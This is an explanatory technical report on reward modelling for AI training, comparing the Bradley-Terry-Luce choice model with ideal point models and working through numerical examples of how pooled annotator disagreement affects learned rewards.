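# Ideal point models and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model in reward modelling from pairwise comparisons

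## Reward models and the Bradley-Terry-Luce assumption

Reward modelling is the step in training an AI system where developers turn people's judgments of its outputs into a numerical score. The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model of choice connects those picks to the score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which assigns each output a single score for all annotators. The ideal point model, an alternative from psychology, represents each annotator and each output as a point in the same space and predicts that an annotator prefers the nearer output. The choice between the two models matters most when annotators disagree because they want different things.

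### Comparisons and the uses of a reward model

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One output proposes a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. If an annotator picks the polite output, the comparison is recorded as the prompt, the winner and the loser. This basic format doesn't include a score or a reason for the choice.

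A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number meant to reflect how much people prefer that output. Developers need it to score outputs that nobody has compared, including ones that do not exist yet. This differs from ranking a fixed list of competitors, each of which can be compared many times. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, 130 models had each been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average by 2024, so a table with one score per model was enough. An output in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features of the text.

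The simplest use of a reward model is selection. A language model writes N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the developer keeps the highest (best-of-N sampling). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score instead serves as a training signal: an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty holds the language model close to the version from which this training began. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. As Zeng and colleagues show, the ideal solution has a closed form:

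π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y an output, r the reward, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model. It solves this equation for r and substitutes the result into the loss used to train reward models, so it makes the same assumptions about how people choose.

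### The formula and the loss

Let A and B be two outputs for one prompt, and let u(A) and u(B) be positive numbers that stand for their strengths. The ratio form of the BTL model is

P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

Writing each strength as an exponential, u = exp(r), gives the logistic form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A reward model returns the number r, called the utility or score. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model predicts that A wins 75% of comparisons. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths, so r(A) is 1.10 and r(B) is 0, and applying σ to their difference gives the same probability, σ(1.10) = 0.75. Doubling the difference to 2.20 raises the odds that A wins from 3:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%.

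To fit the reward model, developers search for the network parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice they minimise the negative log-likelihood:

loss = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over all comparisons

In the example, a win for A adds −log 0.75 = 0.29 to the loss, and a win for B adds −log 0.25 = 1.39. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite result. A win for A therefore pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 0.25, and a win for B pulls them together with a weight of 0.75.

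The formula depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every output for a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. Zeng and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, and that fixing the reward of one reference output removes the ambiguity. When annotators compare only outputs for the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first output is better. The constant is harmless in use because it doesn't change which output for a prompt scores highest or, after normalisation, the trained model in the equation above.

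### From handwriting scales to language models

The idea behind the formula goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* to build scales for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He concluded that each specimen produces an inner response that fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases, Case V, the responses to all specimens fluctuate equally. The distance between two specimens is then 1.414 times the normal deviate of the proportion of judgments that favour one over the other. If 75% of judgments favour one specimen, the deviate is 0.674 and the distance is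 0.95 units.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the ratio form in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his choice axiom, which requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added or removed. If three outputs have strengths 3, 1 and 1, the odds between the first and the second are 3 to 1 whether or not the third is available. According to a Decision Science News piece on Luce's work, the axiom implies the ratio rule, which says that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all available options.

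Reward-modelling data usually contain only pairs, with no third option to add or remove. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes that for binary choice the classical foundation is a separate condition, Luce's product rule, which requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Pairwise data can contradict the BTL model by violating this rule, if annotators judge the same pairs often enough to estimate the odds.

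Machine-learning researchers were already using the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula to rank search results when Paul Christiano and colleagues adopted it in 2017, in the paper that set the pattern for RLHF. Sun, Shen and Ton write in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that Christiano and colleagues justified the formula as a special case of the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and that later work on language models applied it directly.

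The BTL model is still the standard choice. Zeng and colleagues present the BTL loss as the reward-learning step of RLHF in their 2026 tutorial. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the common way to train scalar reward models, which return only a number, and contrasts these with generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Neither type is consistently better in the results that Song and colleagues collect. Of two DeepSeek reward models trained on 237,000 examples each, the generative one scores higher on RewardBench (86.0 to 81.7) and the BTL one scores higher on Preference Proxy Evaluations (67.5 to 62.3). The generative method that Song and colleagues propose also uses the BTL probability. It samples several scores for the winner and several for the loser, then averages σ over all the pairings.

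### Two assumptions under one name

"BTL" combines a claim about the curve that turns a gap in utility into a probability with a claim about whose utility it is. The curve is the link function. In general form,

P(A preferred to B) = F(r(A) − r(B))

where F is increasing and symmetric, so that F(−d) = 1 − F(d). Symmetry guarantees that the prediction does not depend on which output comes first, and that equal utilities give a probability of one half. The BTL model sets F to the logistic function σ. Thurstone's model sets it to the cumulative normal distribution.

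Each link corresponds to a kind of noise. In Zeng and colleagues' random utility account, a decision maker perceives each option's utility plus a random disturbance and chooses the option with the higher total. Independent disturbances from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, yield exactly the logistic link, and normal disturbances yield Thurstone's. The two link curves are close. The table rescales them to agree at 75% and then shows their values at wider gaps in utility.

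| Utility gap, in multiples of the gap that gives 75% | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The predictions differ by at most 1.5 percentage points at these gaps, so distinguishing the links would take many repeated judgments of lopsided pairs.

Sun and colleagues define a class that contains both. They suppose only that an annotator picks the output with the higher true utility with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the utility gap and ξ is any increasing function with values between one half and one. Annotators are therefore more accurate on pairs with larger gaps, but the exact shape of ξ is not specified. Because ξ depends only on the size of the gap, the resulting link is symmetric. Label quality in this class depends on which pairs are chosen as well as on how careful the annotators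 are. For a logistic ξ and normally distributed utilities, they calculate that annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the square of their sensitivity times the standard deviation of the utilities is 1, and 84.3% when it is 10. The increase is the same whether it comes from more sensitive annotators or more varied outputs.

Every model in this wider class still assigns each output one true utility. This is the shared-utility assumption, and changing the link function does not relax it. Sun and colleagues make it explicit when they derive the BTL model for annotation. They give each output a fixed utility r. An annotator perceives r plus a personal bias, and always picks the output with the higher sum. The randomness in the data comes from the biases, and the BTL formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two biases is drawn independently for each comparison from a standard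 logistic distribution.

Independence is a strong condition because an annotator who favours short answers will favour them on the next comparison too. The biases are then correlated, which the derivation rules out. Thurstone saw this difficulty when he extended his law from one observer to a group of judges. He called the extension safe if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen.

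The same formula also describes a single person whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Sun and colleagues note that fixed utilities with randomness in the comparison itself lead to the same model. If a dataset has one label per pair and no record of who gave it, a modeller cannot distinguish one inconsistent person from a group of consistent people with different tastes. Developers who fit one BTL reward function to everybody's comparisons (a pooled fit) treat disagreement as noise in both cases. The shared utility and the logistic link are separate assumptions, however. A modeller can keep the logistic link and give each person a separate utility function, as an ideal point model with a logistic link does, or keep the shared utility and replace the link.

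### Ordering as the only requirement

Sun and colleagues argue that the logistic link is dispensable because a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, a goal they call order consistency. If the learned reward is h(r), where r is the true utility and h is any strictly increasing function, its predicted probabilities may be badly wrong, but best-of-N sampling still returns the same output as it would under r. Training with the BTL loss aims for order consistency and also for accurate probabilities, which they describe as a potentially harder problem.

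The argument holds for selection but applies only partly to RLHF with a penalty, where the solution depends on the size of the reward through exp(r/β). If the starting model gives two outputs equal probability, β is 1, and the rewards are 1 and 0, the trained model produces the outputs in a ratio of 73 to 27. Doubling both rewards preserves their order but changes the ratio to 88 to 12. Developers can undo a uniform scaling of the rewards by adjusting β, but not an h that widens some gaps between rewards and narrows others.

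Sun and colleagues also prove a bound that links a model's agreement with annotators to its agreement with the true order. They assume that the model matches the annotators on at least 1 − δε of comparisons, for small δ and ε, which is 99% when both are 0.1. No model can match fresh labels more often than the labels match the true order, so the bound is informative only when annotators make very few mistakes.

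One proposed alternative to BTL is plain classification. Each output is labelled "won" or "lost", a standard classifier learns to predict the label from that output alone, and its log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how often an output wins against a random opponent, without taking into account which opponent it faced. For outputs that face the same pool of opponents, this probability rises with utility, so ranking outputs by it preserves their order by utility. Developers can also use tools that do not accept paired inputs, such as decision-tree ensembles.

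Sun and colleagues compared a BTL network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a tree-based classifier (LightGBM). They used six base language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. An existing "golden" reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, with errors more likely when the two outputs had similar rewards. The team varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picked the output it scored highest out of 500, and the team measured success by the golden reward of that pick relative to the base model. They did more than 12,000 runs, covering roughly 2,600 distinct set-ups with five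 random seeds each.

The experiments also tested comparisons between outputs for different prompts, which both methods allow. These comparisons tie the scores of different prompts to a common constant. They produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the outputs for a single prompt were similar in quality.

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the classifiers performed better overall and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the BTL network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. All methods were run at a single default configuration, so tuning might change the margins. The simulated labels came from one golden utility through a logistic curve, so both BTL assumptions were true by construction, apart from the scale of the scores. The BTL network still did worse than the classifiers at realistic error rates, which is good evidence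 that the BTL loss is not essential for choosing among outputs. Because every label came from the same golden utility, the comparison does not test the shared-utility assumption.

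## How the ideal point model represents a person's preferences

The ideal point model can drop the shared-utility assumption because it gives each person their own position among the outputs. The patterns of preference it allows are easiest to see in its original form, which described only rankings and had no probabilities.

### Unfolding a ranking

The American psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the idea in 1950 and called the method unfolding. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) traces the ideal point model to his *A Theory of Psychological Scaling* (1952) and describes his main contribution as the analysis of qualitative structure in judgments of similarity and preference. Coombs worked from people's rankings and did not ask them for numerical ratings.

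Suppose that four replies to a prompt differ only in length and are placed on a line at 100, 200, 300 and 600 words. A person whose ideal length is 220 words ranks the 200-word reply first because it is only 20 words from the ideal, followed by the 300-word reply (80 away), the 100-word reply (120 away) and the 600-word reply (380 away). Folding the line at the person's ideal point, so that the two halves lie on top of each other, puts the replies in this same order. Each person's fold is at a different place. The method is called unfolding because the analyst sees only the folded orders and has to unfold them to recover the common line.

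A person's ranking changes only when their ideal point crosses the midpoint between two replies. The four replies here make six pairs, with midpoints at 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. These midpoints divide the line into seven intervals, and people whose ideal points fall in the same interval rank the replies the same way.

| Ideal length (hundreds of words) | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
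| 1.5 to 2 | 2, 1, 3, 6 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2, 3, 1, 6 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 3, 2, 1, 6 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 3, 2, 6, 1 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 3, 6, 2, 1 |
| above 4.5 | 6, 3, 2, 1 |

Of the 24 ways to order four items, at most seven are possible in one dimension. If the replies were evenly spaced, two of the midpoints would coincide and only six rankings would remain. For n items the maximum is n(n − 1)/2 + 1, which for ten items is 46 out of 3,628,800. A shared utility without noise allows only one ranking for everybody.

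In all seven rankings, the shortest or the longest reply comes last. If length is all that matters, a person who ranks the 300-word reply last, below both a shorter and a longer one, contradicts the model. Coombs could also learn something about the spacing of the replies from their order alone. The order 3, 2, 1, 6 can occur only if the gap between the two longest replies is wider than the gap between the two shortest. If the gap between the two shortest were wider, that order would be impossible and 2, 3, 6, 1 would take its place.

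### Several dimensions and the choice of distance

In 1960, Bennett and Hays extended unfolding to several dimensions, so the model can represent replies that differ in more than length. Let the first coordinate be length and the second formality, with reply A at (1, 0) and reply B at (3, 2). The points equally far from both replies form a line that crosses the segment between A and B at a right angle at its midpoint, (2, 1). On this line the two coordinates add up to 3. A person who picks A must have an ideal point whose coordinates add up to less than 3, and for a person who picks B the sum must be more than 3.

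In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in more dimensions it is the equivalent flat surface, which this report also calls a bisecting plane. Each answer to a comparison places the person's ideal point on one side of such a plane. After several answers, the ideal point must lie on the correct side of every plane, and the region where it can lie usually shrinks with each answer.

With more dimensions, the model allows more rankings of the same items. It allows up to 18 rankings of four items in a plane, and all 24 in three dimensions. In general, it allows every ranking of n items once the space has n − 1 dimensions, unless the items' positions are specially aligned. Language models' internal representations of a text (embeddings) often have more than a thousand dimensions, so the requirement that people prefer nearer outputs excludes no ranking of a few dozen outputs. The ideal point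 model makes testable predictions only because one rule, the same for every person, computes the positions of many thousands of outputs from their text.

The predictions also depend on how distance is measured. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on reward models built from ideal points, calls it a mild assumption that outputs have positions in a vector space, since foundation models supply them, but a strong one that ordinary distance in that space matches human judgments of similarity. Suppose a person's ideal reply has a length of 2.2 and a formality of 3, and two replies lie at (2, 5) and (3, 3). Their squared distances from the ideal are 4.04 and 0.64, so the second reply wins. If formality counts for only a tenth as much as length, the squared distances become 0.44 and 0.64, and the first reply wins. Developers can address this with a learned metric, a measure of distance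 estimated from the comparisons along with the ideal points.

Ideal point models can also use distances in a tree instead of a continuous space. Carroll and De Soete's *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* (1991) describes models that place people and items at the ends of a tree's branches, with forks that represent features. In their illustration, one person is closest to item A, next closest to B and C, which are equally distant, and farthest from D, E and F. The model predicts that this person likes A best, B and C equally, and the other three least.

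### One person's ideal point as a BTL utility

Under Coombs's original rule a person always gives the same answer to the same question. To allow for inconsistent answers, modellers apply a link function to the difference between the squared distances. Let a and b be the positions of outputs A and B, let z be the person's ideal point, and let |a − z| be the distance between a and z. Then

P(A preferred to B) = F(|b − z|² − |a − z|²)

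where F is a link function, as before.

For a person with an ideal of 2.2, the replies at 1, 2 and 3 have squared distances of 1.44, 0.04 and 0.64. With a logistic link, the reply at 2 beats the reply at 3 with probability σ(0.60) = 0.65 and the reply at 1 with probability σ(1.40) = 0.80. The reply at 3 beats the reply at 1 with probability σ(0.80) = 0.69. These probabilities depend on the unit of measurement. If length were measured in single words instead of hundreds, the squared distances would be 10,000 times as large and every choice would be practically certain. A modeller therefore needs to multiply the difference by a sensitivity constant, or use a learned space whose scale has the same effect.

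These are also the probabilities of a BTL model. If the utility of an output is minus its squared distance from the ideal point,

r(A) = −|a − z|²

then the difference r(A) − r(B) is exactly the quantity inside F, and with F = σ the formula is the BTL formula. The three replies have utilities of −1.44, −0.04 and −0.64. They satisfy Luce's product rule, as BTL utilities must: the 2 beats the 3 at odds of 1.82 to 1, the 3 beats the 1 at 2.23 to 1, and the product, 4.06, gives the odds at which the 2 beats the 1.

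*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the preprint, notes that the ideal point model with a sigmoid (logistic) link is a BTL model whose score is based on distance. It adds that both models, in this basic form, assume a single true ranking and treat departures from it as noise. An ideal point that everyone shares is therefore just another shared utility, and the model can represent disagreement only when people have different ideal points.

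A flexible BTL reward can also fit the choices of one person with a fixed ideal point. For example, a neural network trained with the BTL loss on this person's choices could learn a score that rises up to 220 words and then falls, without using an ideal point. Conversely, an ideal point model can reproduce any BTL reward r that never exceeds some constant C, if the developer is free to learn the positions. The developer can place each output on a line at the square root of C − r, with the ideal point at zero. Minus the squared distance is then r − C, which differs from r only by a constant and so predicts the same choices. Comparing how well the two models predict one such person's choices therefore cannot show which model is right.

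The ideal point model does add structure, in the form of a finite peak and a set of coordinates that people share with outputs. Once the positions and the metric are fixed, each person has a best amount of every feature, and utility falls in all directions from there. Because the coordinates are shared, only the ideal has to change to predict another person's choices. For a second person with an ideal of 2.8, the squared distances to the same three replies are 3.24, 0.64 and 0.04, so the reply at 3 now beats the reply at 2 with probability 0.65. The coordinates also let a modeller predict from very few answers. If someone consistently chooses the reply at 2 over those at 1 and 3, their ideal lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the 600-word reply should come last even though they have never seen it. A separate table of BTL scores for each person would not predict anything about that reply.

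Marketing researchers used such maps well before anyone trained reward models. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) used paired comparisons to represent consumers as ideal points and products as points in the same space. Only the relative positions have meaning. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space, including the people and the items, leaves all distances and therefore all predictions unchanged. Similarly, adding the same constant to every BTL score does not change the BTL model's predictions.

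A single ideal point can misrepresent a person's preferences. Some people want either a one-line answer or a full essay and dislike everything in between. Their utility has two peaks in length, which no single ideal point on a length axis can reproduce. A learned space might place one-line answers and essays close together, but it would then do so for everyone who shares the space.

### Two cases in which the model becomes linear

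Multiplying out the squared distances shows how the ideal point enters the prediction. The term |z|² appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves

|b − z|² − |a − z|² = 2 z·(a − b) − (|a|² − |b|²)

The dot stands for the scalar product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. With a logistic link, the left-hand side is the log-odds that A beats B. For the replies at 2 and 3 and an ideal of 2.2, the right-hand side is 4.4 × (−1) − (4 − 9) = 0.60, as before.

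For given outputs, the log-odds are linear in the ideal point z. If the ideal length rises by 0.1, the log-odds of preferring the output of length 2 over the output of length 3 fall by 0.2, whatever the ideal length was before. This linearity is a benefit of squaring the distances. Unsquared distances would give the same ranking, but the log-odds would not be linear in z.

In the linear model (or vector model), a person has a weight for every feature of an output, and utility is the weighted sum w·a. A person with a positive weight on length always wants a longer reply. Up to a factor of two, the ideal point model has the utility z·a − |a|²/2, the form that Carroll and De Soete use. This is a linear utility with a penalty for outputs far from the origin, and the penalty creates the peak.

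The penalty stops mattering when the ideal point is very far away. Let z = t·w, where w is a direction of length one and t is the distance to the ideal point, and divide the log-odds by 2t to keep the choices from becoming certain. The result is

w·(a − b) − (|a|² − |b|²) / (2t)

As t grows, the second term disappears and the linear model remains. Carroll and De Soete give the same limit for the random version of the model when the average ideal point is much farther from the centre of the items than any item is. In two dimensions, outputs of equal utility lie on circles around the ideal point, and a small piece of a very large circle is nearly straight.

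An ideal length of 10,000 words, or 100 on the scale above, is far enough away that going from 1 to 2 raises the utility by 197 and going from 2 to 3 raises it by almost the same amount, 195. For the person with an ideal of 2.2, the same steps change it by +1.40 and −0.60.

A developer can therefore mistake an ideal point for a linear preference when all the outputs lie well short of it. Suppose that a person's ideal is 500 words and the dataset contains only replies of 20, 50 and 80 words. Utility rises by 2.79 from 20 to 50 words and by 2.61 from 50 to 80, so a linear model fits nearly as well as the correct one. But the linear model wrongly predicts that the person prefers a 2,000-word reply to a 500-word reply. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both search for outputs with high scores, so they can push a language model's replies into the range where the two models' predictions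 differ.

Most neural reward models end in a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of learned features. The reward can still have a peak, because the features can be nonlinear. If they include length L and its square, the layer can compute 4.4L − L², which peaks at L = 2.2. With a positive weight on L², the curve would have a worst length instead of a best one. The ideal point model prevents this by requiring that weight to be negative.

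The difference from the linear model also disappears when all output vectors have the same length, so that the outputs lie on a sphere around the origin. Then |a|² equals |b|², the second term in the expansion is zero, and the log-odds are 2 z·(a − b) however far the ideal point is from the origin. For example, take outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an ideal point at (0.6, 0.8). The squared distances are 0.80 and 0.40, which differ by 0.40, and twice the difference between the scalar products, 2 × (0.8 − 0.6), is also 0.40. On a sphere, the direction of the ideal point determines which output a person likes best, and its distance from the origin affects only how consistent the choices are.

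The spherical case is common because many embedding models scale their vectors to length one. Chen and colleagues use it in a variant of PAL that measures the angle between a normalised output and an ideal point that depends on the prompt. For a given user and prompt, this variant is linear in learned features. Accurate predictions from it are therefore evidence for personal weights, but they can't show that people have finite peaks in the underlying space.

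### Random ideal points

So far the person's ideal point has been fixed and the noise has come from the link function. In another version of the model, the ideal point varies randomly from one judgment to the next, and the person picks whichever output is nearer to it each time. This version makes predictions that no single utility can match, even for one person.

In this example, a person's ideal point varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the items are at −1, 1 and 2. The person picks the left-hand item of a pair whenever the ideal point at that moment is to the left of the pair's midpoint.

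| Pair | Midpoint | Probability that the left-hand item wins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.93 |

The items at −1 and 1 tie with each other, but the item at 1 beats the item at 2 far more often than the item at −1 does. The difference comes from momentary ideals between 0.5 and 1.5, which occur 24% of the time. When the ideal is in this range, the person prefers the item at 1 to the item at 2, and the item at 2 to the item at −1.

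BTL scores cannot reproduce the table. The tie between the −1 and the 1 requires r(−1) = r(1), so r(−1) − r(2) equals r(1) − r(2), and both items must beat the 2 with the same probability. Replacing the logistic link with the normal one, or with any other increasing function, does not help, because the probability still depends only on the difference in utilities. A BTL model fitted to the same large number of comparisons for each pair misses all three values by about nine percentage points. It predicts that the −1 beats the 2 with probability 0.78, that the 1 beats the 2 with probability 0.84, and that the 1 beats the −1 with probability 0.59 instead of tying with it.

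Psychologists describe this failure in terms of stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability that A beats C to be at least the larger of those two probabilities. The moderate version requires it to be at least the smaller, and the weak version requires it to be at least one half. In the table, the −1 ties with the 1, and the 1 beats the 2 with probability 0.93. Strong transitivity therefore requires the −1 to beat the 2 at least 93% of the time. It wins only 69% of the time, which fails the strong condition but satisfies the moderate one, since the smaller probability is 0.5.

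Carroll and De Soete show that every model based on a difference of utilities, including BTL and Thurstone's Case V, implies strong stochastic transitivity. They argue that this condition is too strong for items that differ in several ways. In their example, a person is indifferent between a trip to Hawaii and a trip to Acapulco, but would always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the person must then always choose Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco. In reality, the dollar would hardly affect that choice. They find weak stochastic transitivity too weak, because it would allow A to be chosen over C only 51% of the time even when A is chosen over B, and B over C, 99% of the time.

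A random ideal point reproduces the holiday pattern. If we add an item at 1.01, almost identical to the one at 1, the item at 1 beats it with probability 0.84, because that is the probability that the ideal point is below their midpoint. With a fixed ideal point at 0 and a logistic link, this probability would be only 0.505. Against the item at −1, the random ideal point gives the item at 1 a probability of 0.500 of winning and the item at 1.01 a probability of 0.498. The small change has a large effect between near-duplicates and almost none against the distant item. Similarly, correcting one typo in a language model's reply may decide a comparison with the uncorrected version but have no effect on a comparison with a reply that takes a different approach.

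The formula for several dimensions shows where the pattern comes from. When the random ideal point has mean m and independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (v(A) − v(B)) / |a − b| ), with v(A) = m·a − |a|²/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is a difference of utilities, as in Thurstone's model, but the formula divides it by the distance between the two items. In the example, the items at −1 and 1 both have v = −0.5 and the item at 2 has v = −2, so the utility difference between the item at 2 and either of the others is 1.5. The items at 1 and 2 are 1 apart, so the person chooses the item at 1 with probability Φ(1.5) = 0.93. The items at −1 and 2 are 3 apart, so the person chooses the item at −1 with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. A shift in the person's position changes the utilities of two similar items by almost the same amount,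 so the difference between them changes little. The difference changes more when the items are dissimilar, which makes choices between them less consistent.

On a single line, this means that people should choose more consistently, at the same utility gap, when both items lie on the same side of the average ideal point than when they lie on opposite sides. Coombs used this kind of reasoning in a 1958 paper on the use of inconsistent preferences in measurement, and psychologists have since tested the prediction in the laboratory. In 1974, Zinnes and Griggs published a version of the model for several dimensions, in which the coordinates of the people and the items follow normal distributions.

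The effect requires both items in a pair to be compared with the same momentary ideal point. If the person drew a new position for each item, the items at −1 and 1 would have the same distribution of distances, and each would beat the item at 2 with probability 0.75. The formula above is from the wandering ideal point model of 1986, which keeps the position fixed within a comparison. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo prove in *The wandering ideal point model* that it implies only moderate stochastic transitivity, unlike other multidimensional probabilistic unfolding models.

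A model can also violate strong transitivity without a peak. Carroll and De Soete also describe a wandering vector model, in which a person's preferences are linear, with weights that vary from one comparison to the next. It has the same formula without the term |a|²/2, and it too implies only moderate transitivity. So a violation of strong transitivity is evidence against a single utility with a fixed link, but not evidence that people have finite ideals. Evidence for an ideal point in particular would have to include a peak or the effect of opposite sides.

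The distribution of ideal points can describe one person over time or a population of people. Carroll and De Soete note that repeated judgments by one person are rarely independent, because people remember their earlier choices and try to be consistent, so researchers usually treat judgments by different people as repeated judgments by one person. Carroll and De Soete did this with 234 undergraduates who had chosen which of nine celebrities to interview. A two-dimensional wandering ideal point model fitted the pooled choices better than the wandering vector model, and Thurstone's Case V fitted poorly. The ideal point model's map, estimated from a single table of proportions, separated politicians, film stars and athletes and placed the average ideal point among the politicians.

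As in a BTL fit, pooled answers don't show whether preferences vary between people or within one person. In the example with items at −1, 1 and 2, a population of perfectly consistent people with normally distributed ideals would produce exactly the same three probabilities as one person who draws a new ideal from that distribution for every comparison. Grouping answers by annotator would distinguish the two cases, because a person with a fixed ideal never makes circular choices, while a person who draws a new ideal each time would make them in about 17% of complete sets of three answers.

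## What one shared utility recovers when people disagree

A pooled BTL fit gives each output one score, so if people want different things, the score has to combine their utilities. Researchers have derived this combination under several sets of assumptions. Most of their results assume unlimited data, which separates the effect of disagreement from that of small samples.

### Two groups and three replies

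In this example, three replies to a prompt are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and people care only about length. The ideal length is 100 words for 72% of people and 300 words for the other 28%. Everyone chooses according to the ideal point model with a logistic link, where a reply's utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal length, in hundreds of words. The three replies then have utilities of 0, −1 and −4 for the larger group and −4, −1 and 0 for the smaller one.

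| Choice | People with ideal 1 | People with ideal 3 | Everyone pooled | BTL fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The last column assumes that annotators compare all three pairs equally often. With the middle reply's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.04 for the shortest reply and −1.01 for the longest. A developer who used these rewards for best-of-N sampling would pick the shortest reply, even though the middle reply has the highest mean utility, at −1 compared with −1.12 for the shortest and −2.88 for the longest.

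The two rankings differ in this way only if the larger group makes up between 70% and 75% of the population. Both rankings start with the middle reply if the share is slightly smaller, and with the shortest if it is larger.

Under squared distance, mean utility has a simple form. If m is the average ideal point and V is the average squared distance of people's ideal points from m, then

mean utility of A = −|a − m|² − V

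In the example, m is 1.56 and V is 0.81. The middle reply is 0.44 from m, and the shortest is 0.56 from it. V is the same for every output, so one shared utility that peaks at m would rank all outputs by mean utility, but the pooled fit doesn't recover that ranking.

This happens because the fit matches choice probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Between the two shorter replies, the smaller group's utility gap (3) is three times the larger group's (1), but its choice probability is only about twice as far from one half (0.45 against 0.23). Strong preferences therefore count for less in the pooled rate than in mean utility.

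### An additivity check and its limits

No three BTL scores can produce the pooled rates in the example, and an analyst can discover this without knowing about the groups. Under Luce's product rule, odds multiply, so the log-odds of 1 over 2 and of 2 over 3 must add up to the log-odds of 1 over 3. The first two pooled log-odds are 0.16 and 1.16, which add up to 1.32, but the pooled log-odds of 1 over 3 are only 0.91.

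Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the general condition in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A BTL model can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair that annotators compare. This follows because h is the strength in the ratio form of the model and its logarithm is the reward.

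In the example, the discrepancy reaches two standard errors only after about 340 comparisons of each pair, far more than preference datasets usually contain. Pukdee and colleagues also show that if developers draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, the probabilities always have the BTL form. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of an output's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. They warn that the BTL form may not hold if someone made the winning response by editing the losing one, and they acknowledge that independence is hard to test in high-dimensional data.

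A population can pass the additivity check and still be deeply divided. If the two groups in the example were equally large, the pooled rates would be 0.39 for 1 over 2, 0.50 for 1 over 3 and 0.61 for 2 over 3. The log-odds are −0.45, 0 and 0.45. The first and third sum to the second, so a BTL model fits perfectly. A population in which everyone mildly prefers the middle reply and is indifferent between the other two would also produce these rates.

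An even split between the shortest and the longest reply can thus mean that annotators are indifferent, or that two equal groups have opposite preferences and each chooses its preferred reply 98% of the time. As with random ideal points, pooled answers can't distinguish these cases, but several answers from each annotator can. If annotators compared the shortest and longest replies twice, without remembering their first answer, their two answers would match 96% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one.

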